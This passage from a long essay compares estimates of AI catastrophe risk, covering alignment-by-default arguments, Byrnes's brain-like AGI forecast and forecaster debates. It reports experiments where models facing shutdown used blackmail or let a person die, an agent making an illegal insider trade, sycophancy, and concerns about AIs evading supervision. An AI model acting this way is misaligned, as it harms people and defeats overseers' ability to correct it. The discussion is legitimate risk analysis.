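So the disagreement is about whether 30% is a believable chance that better methods fail once current training has failed. Harms's best objection is that some of Adelstein's reasons for that figure, including directing a model's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments, are already part of current training, which has failed by this point in the argument. Harms suggests merging the two alignment steps, which gives a 91% chance that one or the other succeeds. For the chance to be that high, the methods would have to arrive in time and the developers of every AI that matters would have to use them. Few people would give so high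 a number if asked directly. The objection doesn't apply to all of Adelstein's reasons, since lie detectors and AI research assistants could help where ordinary training has failed. His 30% still looks too low, though it doesn't follow that 70% is right.

Dividing a question into steps can also raise the final estimate. Harms gives the example of someone who assumes a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of the next century, which implies a 63% chance of doom over the whole century. His own argument against the shutdown step has a similar problem. He lists five things that have to happen: the AI is scary, people notice, they band together, they win, and they ban the technology more or less permanently. He then borrows Adelstein's remark that five steps at 80% each come to about one in three. But these steps are linked too, because people frightened enough to band together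 against an AI are more likely than usual to support a lasting ban.

The events of 2026 partly test the shutdown step. When Harms asked what the smallest sufficient warning would be, Adelstein suggested the first murder by an AI, or an AI running a long-standing criminal enterprise. The Hugging Face incident hurt nobody, so it probably falls short of his standard. The company heads responded by supporting a somewhat slower pace. Adelstein expected small warnings to pass without a shutdown, so this response doesn't refute his 60%, but it shows that people can take a warning seriously and still stop well short of a ban. Harms expects that even after an AI-made bioweapon, governments would be more likely to close civilian research and race each other with state projects.

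### A similar number from very different beliefs

In June 2025 Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, estimated a 2.76% chance that AI would doom humanity by 2040. He worked through the "Doom Train", a list of eleven possible reasons to reject the case for doom, compiled by the podcast host Liron Shapira. Robins and Adelstein agreed on little, despite their similar estimates.

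Robins thought AGI was 85% likely by 2040, with superintelligence soon after. He gave a 40% chance that AI would be aligned by default, and a 20% chance that researchers could align superintelligence if it wasn't. He also gave a 20% chance that people would catch and stop a misaligned AGI, and a 30% chance that intelligence brings moral goodness. A flowchart combined these and his other answers into a risk of 30.63%. His answers on the cruxes were quite close to the "soon, hard, fast, dangerous" package, except that 2040 is a little late for short timelines.

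The number became small because Robins then multiplied it by three further factors:

- 0.75, because earlier predictions of doom have all failed;
- 0.2, because superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) think the risk is tiny;
- 0.6, because AI developers and government officials don't behave as if they expect disaster.

Together these remove 91% of the risk, so the result mostly reflects how much Robins trusted other people over his own analysis. Robins also makes a mathematical slip. He calls these adjustments Bayes factors, which apply to odds rather than probabilities. A probability of 30.63% is odds of about 0.44 to 1. Multiplying by 0.09 gives odds of 0.04 to 1, or a probability of 3.8%.

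The larger problem is that these factors overlap, as Adelstein's steps do. Forecasters who think the risk is tiny presumably know that past predictions of doom were wrong, so Robins partly counted the same reason twice. The forecasters whose figure he used also came from a group chosen for its scepticism, and they answered in the spring of 2023. Among the developers, Amodei gave his 25% estimate a few months after Robins wrote.

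Robins didn't hold the position for long. In Shapira, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a recorded debate, he said new experiments had led him to cut his estimate for alignment by default from 40% to 15% in about three weeks. By the end of the debate, he had revised his factors and raised his total P(doom) from about 3% to 8%. Shapira, who is much more worried, warned that the eleven claims are not independent and that multiplying them gives only a rough answer. By August 2026, Robins had raised his total again, to 17.42% (Robins 2026, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*).

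### The case for alignment by default

Adelstein's view, like Robins's at first, depends a good deal on whether companies can align superintelligence with roughly the methods they already use. Adelstein gives a 70% chance that they can, and he takes Yudkowsky and Soares to give about 0%.

The optimistic case had taken its modern form by 2023, when the alignment researcher Quintin Pope published *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, a response to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Pope put the chance of doom at around 5%. Yudkowsky often compares AI training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures with quite different goals. Pope thinks we can learn almost nothing from the comparison. He argues that evolution could shape only how the brain learns and its built-in rewards, and that it couldn't make our ancestors value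 genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. AI training adjusts the network's thinking directly, and the network probably already has a concept of human values.

Yudkowsky's favourite example is ice cream, which didn't exist when our tastes evolved. Pope replies that people come to love ice cream because eating it sets off their built-in rewards. He concludes that AI developers should avoid rewarding bad actions. He admits that this is hard, because they often train models with learned reward systems that they don't fully understand.

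Pope also doubts that AI minds will be as alien as Yudkowsky expects. He argues that few learning methods work well, and that developers mostly apply them to the same body of human writing. Goals with many examples should be easiest to teach, and people have written far more about acting decently than about covering the world in paperclips. He also expected that new capabilities would usually work with existing alignment methods, because earlier ones had.

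Around the end of 2025, Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* added evidence from how models behave. In one of his examples, a test by Apollo Research, a trading agent based on ChatGPT made an illegal insider trade under pressure. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model had guessed what its managers wanted. The rate of such trades fell almost to zero when the instructions strongly discouraged them and rose almost to 100% when the instructions strongly encouraged them. In another experiment, Cundy and Gleave (2025) rewarded a model's answers based on a lie detector that reads its internal activity, and lies fell from 25% to 5%. The detector kept working, although the model could have learned to fool it.

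Garriga-Alonso concludes that models learn from human text what is good and bad, that training then pushes them fairly easily towards the good, and that each aligned model can help supervise the next. He is "fairly convinced" of this. In a later debate, *Will we get alignment by default*, his critic Simon argued that there may be only one chance to get alignment right and that current methods are too weak to scale up. Using each model to supervise the next also has a weakness, because a model with an unnoticed fault will be a poor judge of whether its successor has the same fault.

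### How critics read the same evidence

Anthropic ran the experiments that changed Robins's mind. Its researchers put leading models in situations where the models faced shutdown. Some used blackmail, and some were willing to let a person die. Adelstein knew of these results and kept his estimate at 70%. He cites work at Google DeepMind which found that the models were confused about what people wanted from them and stopped resisting when asked. Harms is far more worried than Adelstein, but agrees that confusion can easily explain this behaviour in Claude, Anthropic's model. Better models will probably be less confused, so the experiments are weaker evidence against alignment by default than Robins thought.

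Harms also criticizes the training itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the main model is then trained to produce responses that score well. This rewards approval, which isn't the same as goodness. Harms remarks that if slaveholders had used RLHF, the AI would have learned to argue for slavery. A milder example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which learned to flatter users because it was trained on human approval.

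One of Harms's readers replied that Adelstein was using "RLHF" loosely to mean all the ordinary methods, and that companies had largely moved on to newer ones, such as training on written principles. Harms checked with Adelstein and conceded the point. The reader also argued that for many jobs, an AI doesn't need to have solved ethics, and only needs to behave better than the person it replaces. That seems right for an AI doing one person's job, but Harms answers that the standard should be higher for systems that might end up with a lot of power, which are the ones that matter for doom.

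Adelstein and Garriga-Alonso also rely on what models write while reasoning. They argue that current models aren't clever enough to hide a plot, and that nobody has seen them plotting to take over the world. Harms doesn't find this very comforting. He argues that thoughts of world domination wouldn't help a model with its training tasks, so training wouldn't encourage them, and that the models weren't strategic enough to come up with the idea themselves. He expects the first such thoughts to sound kind, such as a plan to reach more people in order to help them.

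He also argues that optimists can't assume that only good habits will carry over to new situations. In most training tasks, a model that runs out of time or computing power is more likely to fail. A model that learns general lessons from its training may therefore learn to pursue resources and self-preservation as ends in themselves, along with politeness. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly say that one of the main challenges to expecting alignment to succeed is that AIs may form goals that conflict with ours.

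### Weak systems first, and what comes after them

*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* gives a more modest reason for hope: the first AI systems to transform the economy could be "really dumb" in many ways. If takeoff is slow, the first systems able to do this will be only just capable enough. LLMs have absorbed a great deal of human culture and might do a lot with it without being good at long-range planning. People could use these limited systems for alignment research before more dangerous ones arrive. According to the post, MIRI's researchers had doubted that AI could be so useful without being dangerous, and LLMs are substantial evidence that it can.

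Adelstein makes a similar assumption when he predicts that there will be years in which AI can help with alignment, partly because agents lag behind chatbots. That gap looks much smaller after the Hugging Face incident. Even if the assumption holds, it isn't enough to show that risk is low. The post's author still finds a 50% P(doom) "totally reasonable" and agrees with a reader who thinks most of the danger comes from the superintelligences that follow a few years later.

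*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) shows how someone can accept much of the optimists' evidence and remain worried. Its author has lowered their P(doom) over the past five years, mainly because of the properties of LLMs and progress in aligning them. They estimate that people have put between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years into AI safety, and that the work is perhaps 10–20% done. If people have put in around 10,000 person-years, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000. That is more than the 15,000–30,000 they estimate for making steam engines safe, and far less than the roughly 3.5 million for the Moon landings. The figures are very rough, and chatbots produced many of them, but the author's conclusion doesn't require much precision: they expect superintelligence to arrive before the work is finished. Short timelines therefore make a low risk estimate harder to defend, even for people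 who think alignment is fairly easy, because there may not be enough time to do the work.

Much of the optimists' evidence also comes from AI that learns mainly by imitating human text and reasons in words people can read. Companies increasingly add reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards a system for getting results over many steps. Some people fear that enough of this training would produce a system that pursues its goals by whatever means work and is influenced less and less by the human text it started with. New designs might differ even more from the AI that the evidence comes from, by reasoning in a form people can't read or by continuing to learn after release. The researcher Steven Byrnes expects the dangerous AI to come from a completely different design.

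Pope would answer that alignment methods have carried over to new techniques before. That is some evidence that developers will be able to apply them again, but a method can run well on a new design and still fail to align it.

Such a change could be the hidden cause in the earlier example. It would weaken the good character that models take from human text, make plots harder to spot, and make researchers' AI assistants less trustworthy. Suppose someone gives such a change a 25% chance, expects it to defeat most alignment methods, and is otherwise even more optimistic than Adelstein about current training. They would give current training the same 30% chance of failing, but their total would be at least 6%, and closer to 13% if the change also made near misses rarer and the AI harder to defeat.

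## Why do some people who doubt today's AI still expect disaster?

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, doubts that LLMs will ever become superintelligent but thinks AI will probably kill everyone. These views would conflict only if dangerous AI had to come from LLMs.

Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, argued that doubts about LLMs don't answer worries about AI in general, though people often treat them as if they do. He called himself an "LLM plateau-ist" because he expected LLMs to level off before becoming transformative AI, meaning AI that radically changes the world. But the case for worrying about AI is much older than LLMs, and if they fall short, he argued, people will sooner or later build something else that could be just as dangerous.

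One of Byrnes's examples was Sarah Constantin's blog post "Why I am not an AI doomer", though he thought she should have picked a different title. She accepted that AGI is possible, that it would kill everyone by default, and that making it value human life would be hard or even impossible. She disagreed only with the claim that this would happen soon and through scaling up LLMs.

In June 2026 he added a note withdrawing the word "plateau". He compared LLMs to chess engines, which get much better with each version but will never take over the world. He now says that LLMs might keep improving at some things but will always be bad at certain others that they need to become transformative.

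The correction makes Byrnes's view clearer but harder to test. A forecast that LLMs will level off fails if they keep improving, but nobody can refute a forecast about unnamed weaknesses. Byrnes says he has never published his full case against LLMs, and in 2023 he explained that describing what they lack might help someone build it. He has, however, said that he doesn't expect LLMs to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help, or to match humans at the kind of research that produces a whole new type of AI. He also counts reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers as part of what an LLM is, so he can't dismiss a success that relied on it by saying the system wasn't an LLM.

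Other well-known doubters also expect a new design. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) but won't be an LLM, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a mixture of deep learning and something else. LeCun rates the risk as low. Marcus's view of the risk can't be inferred from his forecast about the design. Byrnes calls these people his "strange bedfellows". Since LeCun shares Byrnes's doubts about LLMs but not his fear, the fear must come from what Byrnes expects of the next design.

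### A brain-like design that arrives suddenly

In June 2025, Byrnes set out his expectations in two posts called "Foom & Doom". The first covers "foom", slang for an extremely fast takeoff, and the second, *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), covers alignment.

Byrnes starts from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which contains about 100 million similar units. Nobody knows how they work, but he believes that they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. He thinks this algorithm can't be very complicated, because the instructions for building the brain and the rest of the body have to fit into about 25,000 genes. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the savannah. He concludes that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence", that LLMs don't have it, and that someone will eventually find it.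 The resulting "brain-like AGI" would learn from rewards, as people do, instead of by imitating human text.

He expects this design to need very little computing power. He guesses that a single GPU, the graphics chip in a gaming PC, could train an AI from scratch and run it at human level and speed. He thinks training would take about a thousandth of the computation used to train the leading LLMs of 2022.

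Byrnes also estimates that getting from the first version that looks impressive to superintelligence would take only 0–30 person-years of research. By his reading, the *AI 2027* scenario puts millions of person-years into that gap, even though its takeoff is already fast. He thinks the gap is larger for LLMs because imitating people makes them useful long before they are superintelligent. An AI that learns from scratch lacks this head start, so most of the hard work comes before anybody finds it useful. He compares it to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond any human takes very little more.

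Byrnes therefore expects takeoff to last between zero and two years. At the short end, an AI would go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in a single training run, perhaps within a week. It might redesign itself in the process, but it wouldn't have to. Its developers might still be testing it when it became superintelligent, in a world much like today's.

Byrnes thinks regulating data centres would do little to prevent this. Once the method is known, he expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train such a system, so knowing what the biggest data centres are running would help governments only slightly. In the 2023 post he argued that even a pause on giant models would probably backfire if the dangerous AI isn't an LLM, because researchers who couldn't scale up would put more effort into new algorithms. He would prefer researchers to keep the relevant ideas to themselves,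 though he doesn't expect that to delay dangerous AI for long.

The hardware estimate is one of the shakier steps. A reader objected that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, roughly 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming GPU. Byrnes thinks the brain holds far less information. In 2023 he guessed it would fit on one GPU and was almost certain it would fit on 1,000. This range matters for his view of regulation because governments can't keep track of everyone who owns a gaming computer, but they could plausibly find most of the groups with 1,000 of the best chips.

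The comparison with AlphaZero is also weaker than it looks. A program can play millions of games against itself because the rules are exact and every game has a clear result. Running a company has no exact rules, and it can take years to find out whether a decision was right. Byrnes can reply that people learn to run companies without millions of attempts, so a good enough algorithm could do it too. That shows such an algorithm is possible, but not how much work it would take to turn a weak version into a strong one.

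Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects a more gradual change. In a comment on the second post, he argues that developers will have worse versions of the new kind of AGI before they have a full one, and that they will probably use LLMs as a component. He also points out that the field has already moved from systems like MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, to LLMs without a huge jump in benchmark scores. Byrnes answers that for the change to be gradual, something would have to hold the new design back for a long time after it first showed promise, and he can't see what would. His argument isn't strong, because people often discover what slows a technology down only when they try to build it.

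Nobody has yet shown a system that looks like Byrnes's design, but this is weak evidence against him. He predicts that it will look like a niche curiosity until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, so he and someone who thinks the design is impossible would both expect to see nothing now. This also means that almost nothing could confirm his forecast until it was nearly too late to act on it. For now, the case depends on how much you infer from the brain. The brain is proof that a very capable learning algorithm exists, but not that people will find it within decades or could quickly improve a first version.

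### Why alignment methods might not carry over

Byrnes accepts much of the optimists' evidence about LLMs. He agrees that the models generally seem nice, and he finds it implausible that this is just a front. But he thinks their niceness comes from how they learn.

An LLM first learns to predict human text and then produces text of the same kind. Byrnes credits this stage with about 99% of an LLM's competence and thinks later training mostly selects among habits the model already has. In his partly made-up example, an untrained network has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult proof. Learning from text raises the chance to 0.1%, a factor of 10⁴⁷, and all the later training raises it to 30%, a factor of only 300. When people write something kind, they aren't usually plotting to betray the reader, so a model that imitates their writing will tend to be kind in the same way.

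A brain-like AI would get its goals from a reward function, the part of the program that scores how well it is doing. It would study people the way it studied everything else. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man in a queue for ice cream. You learn that people who join the queue get ice cream, but that gives you a reason to join only if you already like ice cream. Most people are also somewhat inclined to copy others and fit in, which Byrnes attributes to built-in social drives. An AI without such drives could understand kindness well and still be kind only when it was useful.

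Developers would therefore need a reward function that makes an AI care about people, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write one. If people reward the AI for behaviour that looks good to them, they also reward bad behaviour they don't notice, so the AI may learn not to get caught. RLHF has a similar flaw, but it only slightly adjusts a model that already behaves much as people do, and developers deliberately limit how much it can change the model. In a brain-like AI, all the behaviour would have to come from the rewards.

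Supervision would be harder too, because this AI would keep learning as it worked. Suppose it has spent six months planning a new company. A weaker AI supervising it couldn't just check one decision in a thousand, because each decision depends on what the stronger AI learned along the way. The supervisor would have to redo most of the project to understand it. Doing so would expose the supervisor to the same new ideas and options, which might change its goals as well.

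Greenblatt thinks many methods would carry over to a new design, including RLHF, interpretability (working out what is happening inside a model) and control (limiting what a misaligned AI can do). He is probably right about some of them. Interpretability and control depend less than RLHF does on where an AI's goals come from, so they are more likely to work on a new design. But researchers would need time to adapt them, and would have little if takeoff lasted weeks. As with regulation, Byrnes's answer here follows largely from his one belief about the next design.

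He gives no exact P(doom) in these posts, but he calls estimates of 50% or less bizarrely over-optimistic, so his own is presumably much higher. He doesn't think alignment is hopeless, and he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because he expects programmers to choose the AI's basic drives directly. Evolution gave humans drives such as hunger, and those drives then shaped what people wanted, which left more room for things to go wrong. He also thinks human compassion comes from the brain's equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, and he is trying to work out what they are.

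### Does needing a new design buy much time?

Byrnes tends to say that the next type of AI is "probably 5 to 25 years" away. Counting from June 2025, that means 2030 to 2050. He stresses that nobody knows and doesn't rule out a shorter or longer wait, and he gave the same range in June 2026. He defends the early end by noting that only five years separated the first LLMs in 2018 from GPT-4 in 2023. Even if AGI is 25 years away, he thinks he is much more likely to die from an AI catastrophe than from everything else put together.

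Byrnes's timelines are long only compared with the shortest forecasts. The early end of his range matches Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI as of November 2025, and part of the range falls within the ten years that count as short. His views are therefore hard to classify. If his timelines count as long, his position is cross-cutting, because he departs from the "late, easy, slow, safe" package on takeoff, alignment and society's response. If they count as short, he holds the familiar worried package but expects a different kind of machine.

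Alexander argues that the need for a new design shouldn't be very comforting, even to people with no interest in Byrnes's theory of the brain. In May 2026 he asked how long ago the last advance of similar size had happened. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, was nine years old, and modern deep learning was 16. He then applied Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again.

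The rule assumes that we are at a random point in the gap between two advances. Suppose the last one was *a* years ago and a fraction *u* of the gap has passed. The whole gap is then *a*/*u* years long, and the remaining wait is *a*/*u* − *a*. This is no more than *t* years if *u* is at least *a*/(*a* + *t*). Since *u* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance of that is 1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*), which simplifies to:

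P(advance within *t* years) = *t* / (*a* + *t*)

With *a* = 9, the chance of an advance is 25% within 3 years (3/12) and 50% within 9 years (9/18). The table applies the formula to four advances from Alexander's list, though he uses only the middle two.

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to reason step by step (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
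| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

Alexander concludes that people who think AGI needs a new design should still give it a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years.

The result depends heavily on which past advance you choose. The transformer seems a suitable comparison for LeCun's view, since he expects AGI to use deep learning but not LLMs. Byrnes's view may require a bigger advance. A footnote to his 2023 post suggests he thought the most likely design lay outside deep learning, which would make 1967 the better comparison. The formula would then give only a 30% chance of an advance within 25 years, which wouldn't support his "probably".

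The formula also allows for very long waits. With *a* = 9, the next advance has a 25% chance of taking more than 27 years and a 10% chance of taking more than 81. Long waits have happened before. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the formula would have given even odds of a comparable advance by 1985. If that advance was modern deep learning, it took until 2010. The formula would have given a wait that long about a one in five chance, so its forecast was off, but not badly.

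The next big advance also might not be the one that AGI needs. If there is only an even chance that it is, the 25% chance within three years falls to about 12.5%. Even if it is the right advance, developers may need time to make use of it. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, and a similar delay would mean a 25% chance within eight years instead of three. Alexander expects a much shorter delay this time, because companies spent most of those five years scaling up and now have the computing power.

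He thinks his figures are, if anything, too slow, since AI has far more researchers than it used to and AI systems will increasingly help them. But he argues that the leading companies won't risk much on new designs while LLMs keep improving. If so, much of the extra effort will go into LLMs, and a new design could take longer than the formula implies. If LLMs did stop improving, he expects companies to try the proposals they already have and start making progress again within months, which would require one of those proposals to work.

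A reader of Byrnes's first post used the cost of computing to consider the chance of AGI within ten years. In 2025, a training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000, so researchers can now afford many experiments on that scale. The reader didn't think this alone put the chance above about 25%. That figure is between the table's figures for deep learning and the multi-layer perceptron, although the reader's method is quite different.

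These estimates are imprecise, but they support Alexander's main point that the need for a new design isn't enough to show that AGI is many decades away. You would also need a reason to think that the missing advance is more like the one in 1967 than the one in 2017.

### What the results of 2026 mean for the doubters

People had told Byrnes that if a much more powerful type of AI were possible, someone would have found it already, given how much money it would make. He replied that a $1 million prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, had long gone unclaimed, and that even billions of dollars might not have been enough to produce a proof.

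On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had made with an unreleased version of Claude. Two organisations behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The prize's organisers haven't yet decided whether to pay out, as Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

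The proof doesn't undermine Byrnes's point. GPT-3 came 161 years after Riemann's paper, and the proof took another six, so a valuable discovery can go unmade for a long time. The proof also fits his view that such discoveries can come with little warning. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts being asked at dinner, the night before the announcement, whether an AI proof was still several years away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

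The result counts more heavily against another of Byrnes's claims. In 2025 he wrote that LLMs have a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge because they get almost all their power from imitating human text. Claude had no human proof of the Riemann hypothesis to imitate. De Toffoli and Duede list other AI successes in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*: an 80-year-old conjecture disproved in May, OpenAI's proof of another million-dollar problem in September, and its hundreds of further solutions in October.

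Progress on the Riemann hypothesis itself was also fast. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove it but had found a related result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how AI proved a weaker version in October and human experts worked through that proof. The full proof came a month later.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing" but rejected the idea that AI did it alone. Alpöge guided the work over several months, and Marcus argues that a real AGI wouldn't have needed him. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in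 the argument. This supports the doubters' view that LLMs still need people to direct large projects, but not the view that LLMs can only rearrange what people already know.

Other critics, such as De Toffoli and Duede, object that a proof should give people understanding, which this one doesn't. Landymore reports that it is about 60,000 pages long, and that Alpöge later said his original figure of over 250,000 was a joke. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, nevertheless thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in mathematics. The proof's obscurity is no reason to worry less about AI risk, since an AI's plan can work without anybody understanding it.

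A less famous project is a better test of Byrnes's theory. In *Foom & Doom 2* he argued that open-ended progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones and continually building on them. He thought the LLMs of 2025 couldn't really do all of this, because they had no good way to discard their mistakes and permanently keep what worked. In 2026 dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a job that Anthropic says people had expected to take years. The agents proved 30,300 theorems, and the final proof used 29,500 of them. Lean rejected any proof with an error, and the agents used the theorems that passed to prove harder ones.

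These agents were following a proof humans had already found, so they didn't need to discover much new mathematics. Still, they generated, selected and built on a very large number of results without storing them in the model itself. Byrnes seems to have been wrong that LLMs can't do this, at least where a computer can check each step, which it can't do for a business plan or a theory of alignment.

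Only some AI research is easy to test. Yudkowsky fears that the methods behind the Riemann proof will make AI very good at anything people can test, including making better AI. Developers can quickly test many changes to an existing model, and Amodei says AI is already helping to build its successors. In June 2026 Byrnes still compared LLMs as research tools to software libraries and websites for sharing code. That now looks like an underestimate for improving existing designs, but he could still be right about inventing new ones. A radically different design will often do badly on the usual tests at first, so those tests are a poor guide to which new designs are worth pursuing.

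The doubters should therefore be less confident than they were. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Carlini recommended wide margins of error because LLM progress showed no sign of slowing down but could still hit an unexpected obstacle. The results since then make an early obstacle less likely, but they don't show that LLMs can reach superintelligence.

Byrnes doesn't think we would be much safer if LLMs could become AGI. He thinks they could do so only through much more reinforcement learning and some form of continuous learning, which would erode what makes them nice. LLMs might also invent the brain-like design he expects, making it arrive sooner. In 2023 he wrote that he would be only slightly less concerned if he thought LLMs were enough to reach AGI.

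But better LLMs should make him more hopeful about alignment research. He considers today's LLMs "basically fine" but has doubted that they are capable enough to make a big difference. If they are more capable than he thought, they could help him work out a safe reward function before anyone builds a brain-like AI. But researchers can't easily check such a function until they have an AI powerful enough to use it, so LLMs' success in mathematics is a poor guide to how much they would help.

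## Why do forecasters who expect slow change still see large risk in the long run?

Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to become superintelligent very suddenly. Other people expect gradual change and still don't think AI is safe. The clearest example comes from a structured debate that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at only 0.12%, but they put the chance that AI would do severe harm within 1,000 years at 30%. Participants who were far more worried put the chance of severe harm over the same period at 40%.

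### How the debate worked

The institute had held a large forecasting tournament in 2022. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). Long discussions hardly narrowed the gap, and some readers suspected the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for worrying.

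*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a second attempt with fewer people and much more discussion. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a version of the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them. Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on a forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view.

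By the end, both groups could explain the other side's best arguments well, but their estimates had barely changed. The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the political reaction to AI that spring, rather than anything a sceptic had told them.

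| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| World economy grows over 15% in a single year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping events | 2450 | 2045 |

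"Existential catastrophe" is defined strictly here, as either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The third row uses a lower threshold, and the groups are still far apart.

Each side had only 11 people, so these medians may not represent superforecasters or safety researchers in general. Final estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe also varied widely within each group, from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned participants.

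### Powerful AI without a catastrophe

The sceptics differ from Ben, in the invented example of conditional risk, who thinks AI is very dangerous but a long way off. They were slightly more confident than the concerned group that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. Dividing their 0.12% estimate of the risk by their 90% chance that powerful AI arrives gives a risk of about 0.13% if it does, compared with about 23% for the concerned group.

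Dividing the medians gives only rough figures, because the forecaster with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other, and because AI that falls short of "powerful" could also cause a catastrophe. But no reasonable correction would close a gap of more than a hundredfold.

The definition of powerful AI matters more. The researchers defined it as AI that exceeds human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Many sceptics thought the remaining 5% could hold AI back for a long time, just as the last few difficult situations have held back self-driving cars. They expected robots to lag behind software, and they doubted that AI could learn enough from text alone. They also expected firms to take a long time to adopt powerful AI after it was built, and they gave a 20.4% chance that it would not come into wide use by 2100, compared with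 the concerned group's 4%.

This explains how someone can expect powerful AI this century but not expect AI to displace humans as the main force until 2450. The researchers described displacement as AI having at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. Three of the 11 sceptics thought this would never happen, and some participants didn't think it would necessarily be bad.

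Perhaps the sceptics do resemble Ben, with 2450 as the date that matters. One participant, whom the researchers call Gus, reasoned partly this way. Gus gave a 15% chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction, but only a 0.5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, partly because they thought sentience would take conceptual breakthroughs that might not come this century. Another, called James, said their view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

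Timing can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose the sceptics accepted the concerned group's 23% risk once AI reached the dangerous stage. To reach 0.12% overall, they would have to think there was only about a 0.5% chance of AI reaching that stage by 2100 (0.12 / 23). A median date of 2450 doesn't imply a chance that low.

Their other arguments would apply whenever the AI arrived. They thought few of the goals an AI might have would give it a reason to kill everyone, and that doing so would be very hard anyway because people live in so many places and conditions. They expected society to react to early signs of danger. They also distrusted long theoretical arguments, and they treated survival as the default, thinking many things would have to go wrong for humans to go extinct. The concerned group thought many things would have to go right for humans to survive, and eight weeks of discussion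 didn't resolve the disagreement.

### Where the 30% comes from

The sceptics' long-run figure looks like evidence that they expect disaster, only later. A simple calculation tests this. Suppose the risk were the same every year, at a rate *h*, and came to 30% over 1,000 years:

(1 − *h*)^1000 = 0.7

If the 30% risk over 1,000 years were spread evenly, the yearly risk would be about 0.036%, and the risk from 2023 to 2100 would be 1 − 0.7^(77/1000), or about 2.7%. The sceptics put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, more than 20 times lower. Either they expected most of the danger to come after 2100, or the 30% includes harms other than existential catastrophe, or both.

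The 30% certainly covers more. It includes three routes to extinction, a fall of more than half in the human population, and two kinds of lasting misery. The researchers defined misery by a survey that asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. The typical country scored 5.7 in 2020–2022, and a score below 4 would count. Participants also estimated the chance of each outcome by 2100:

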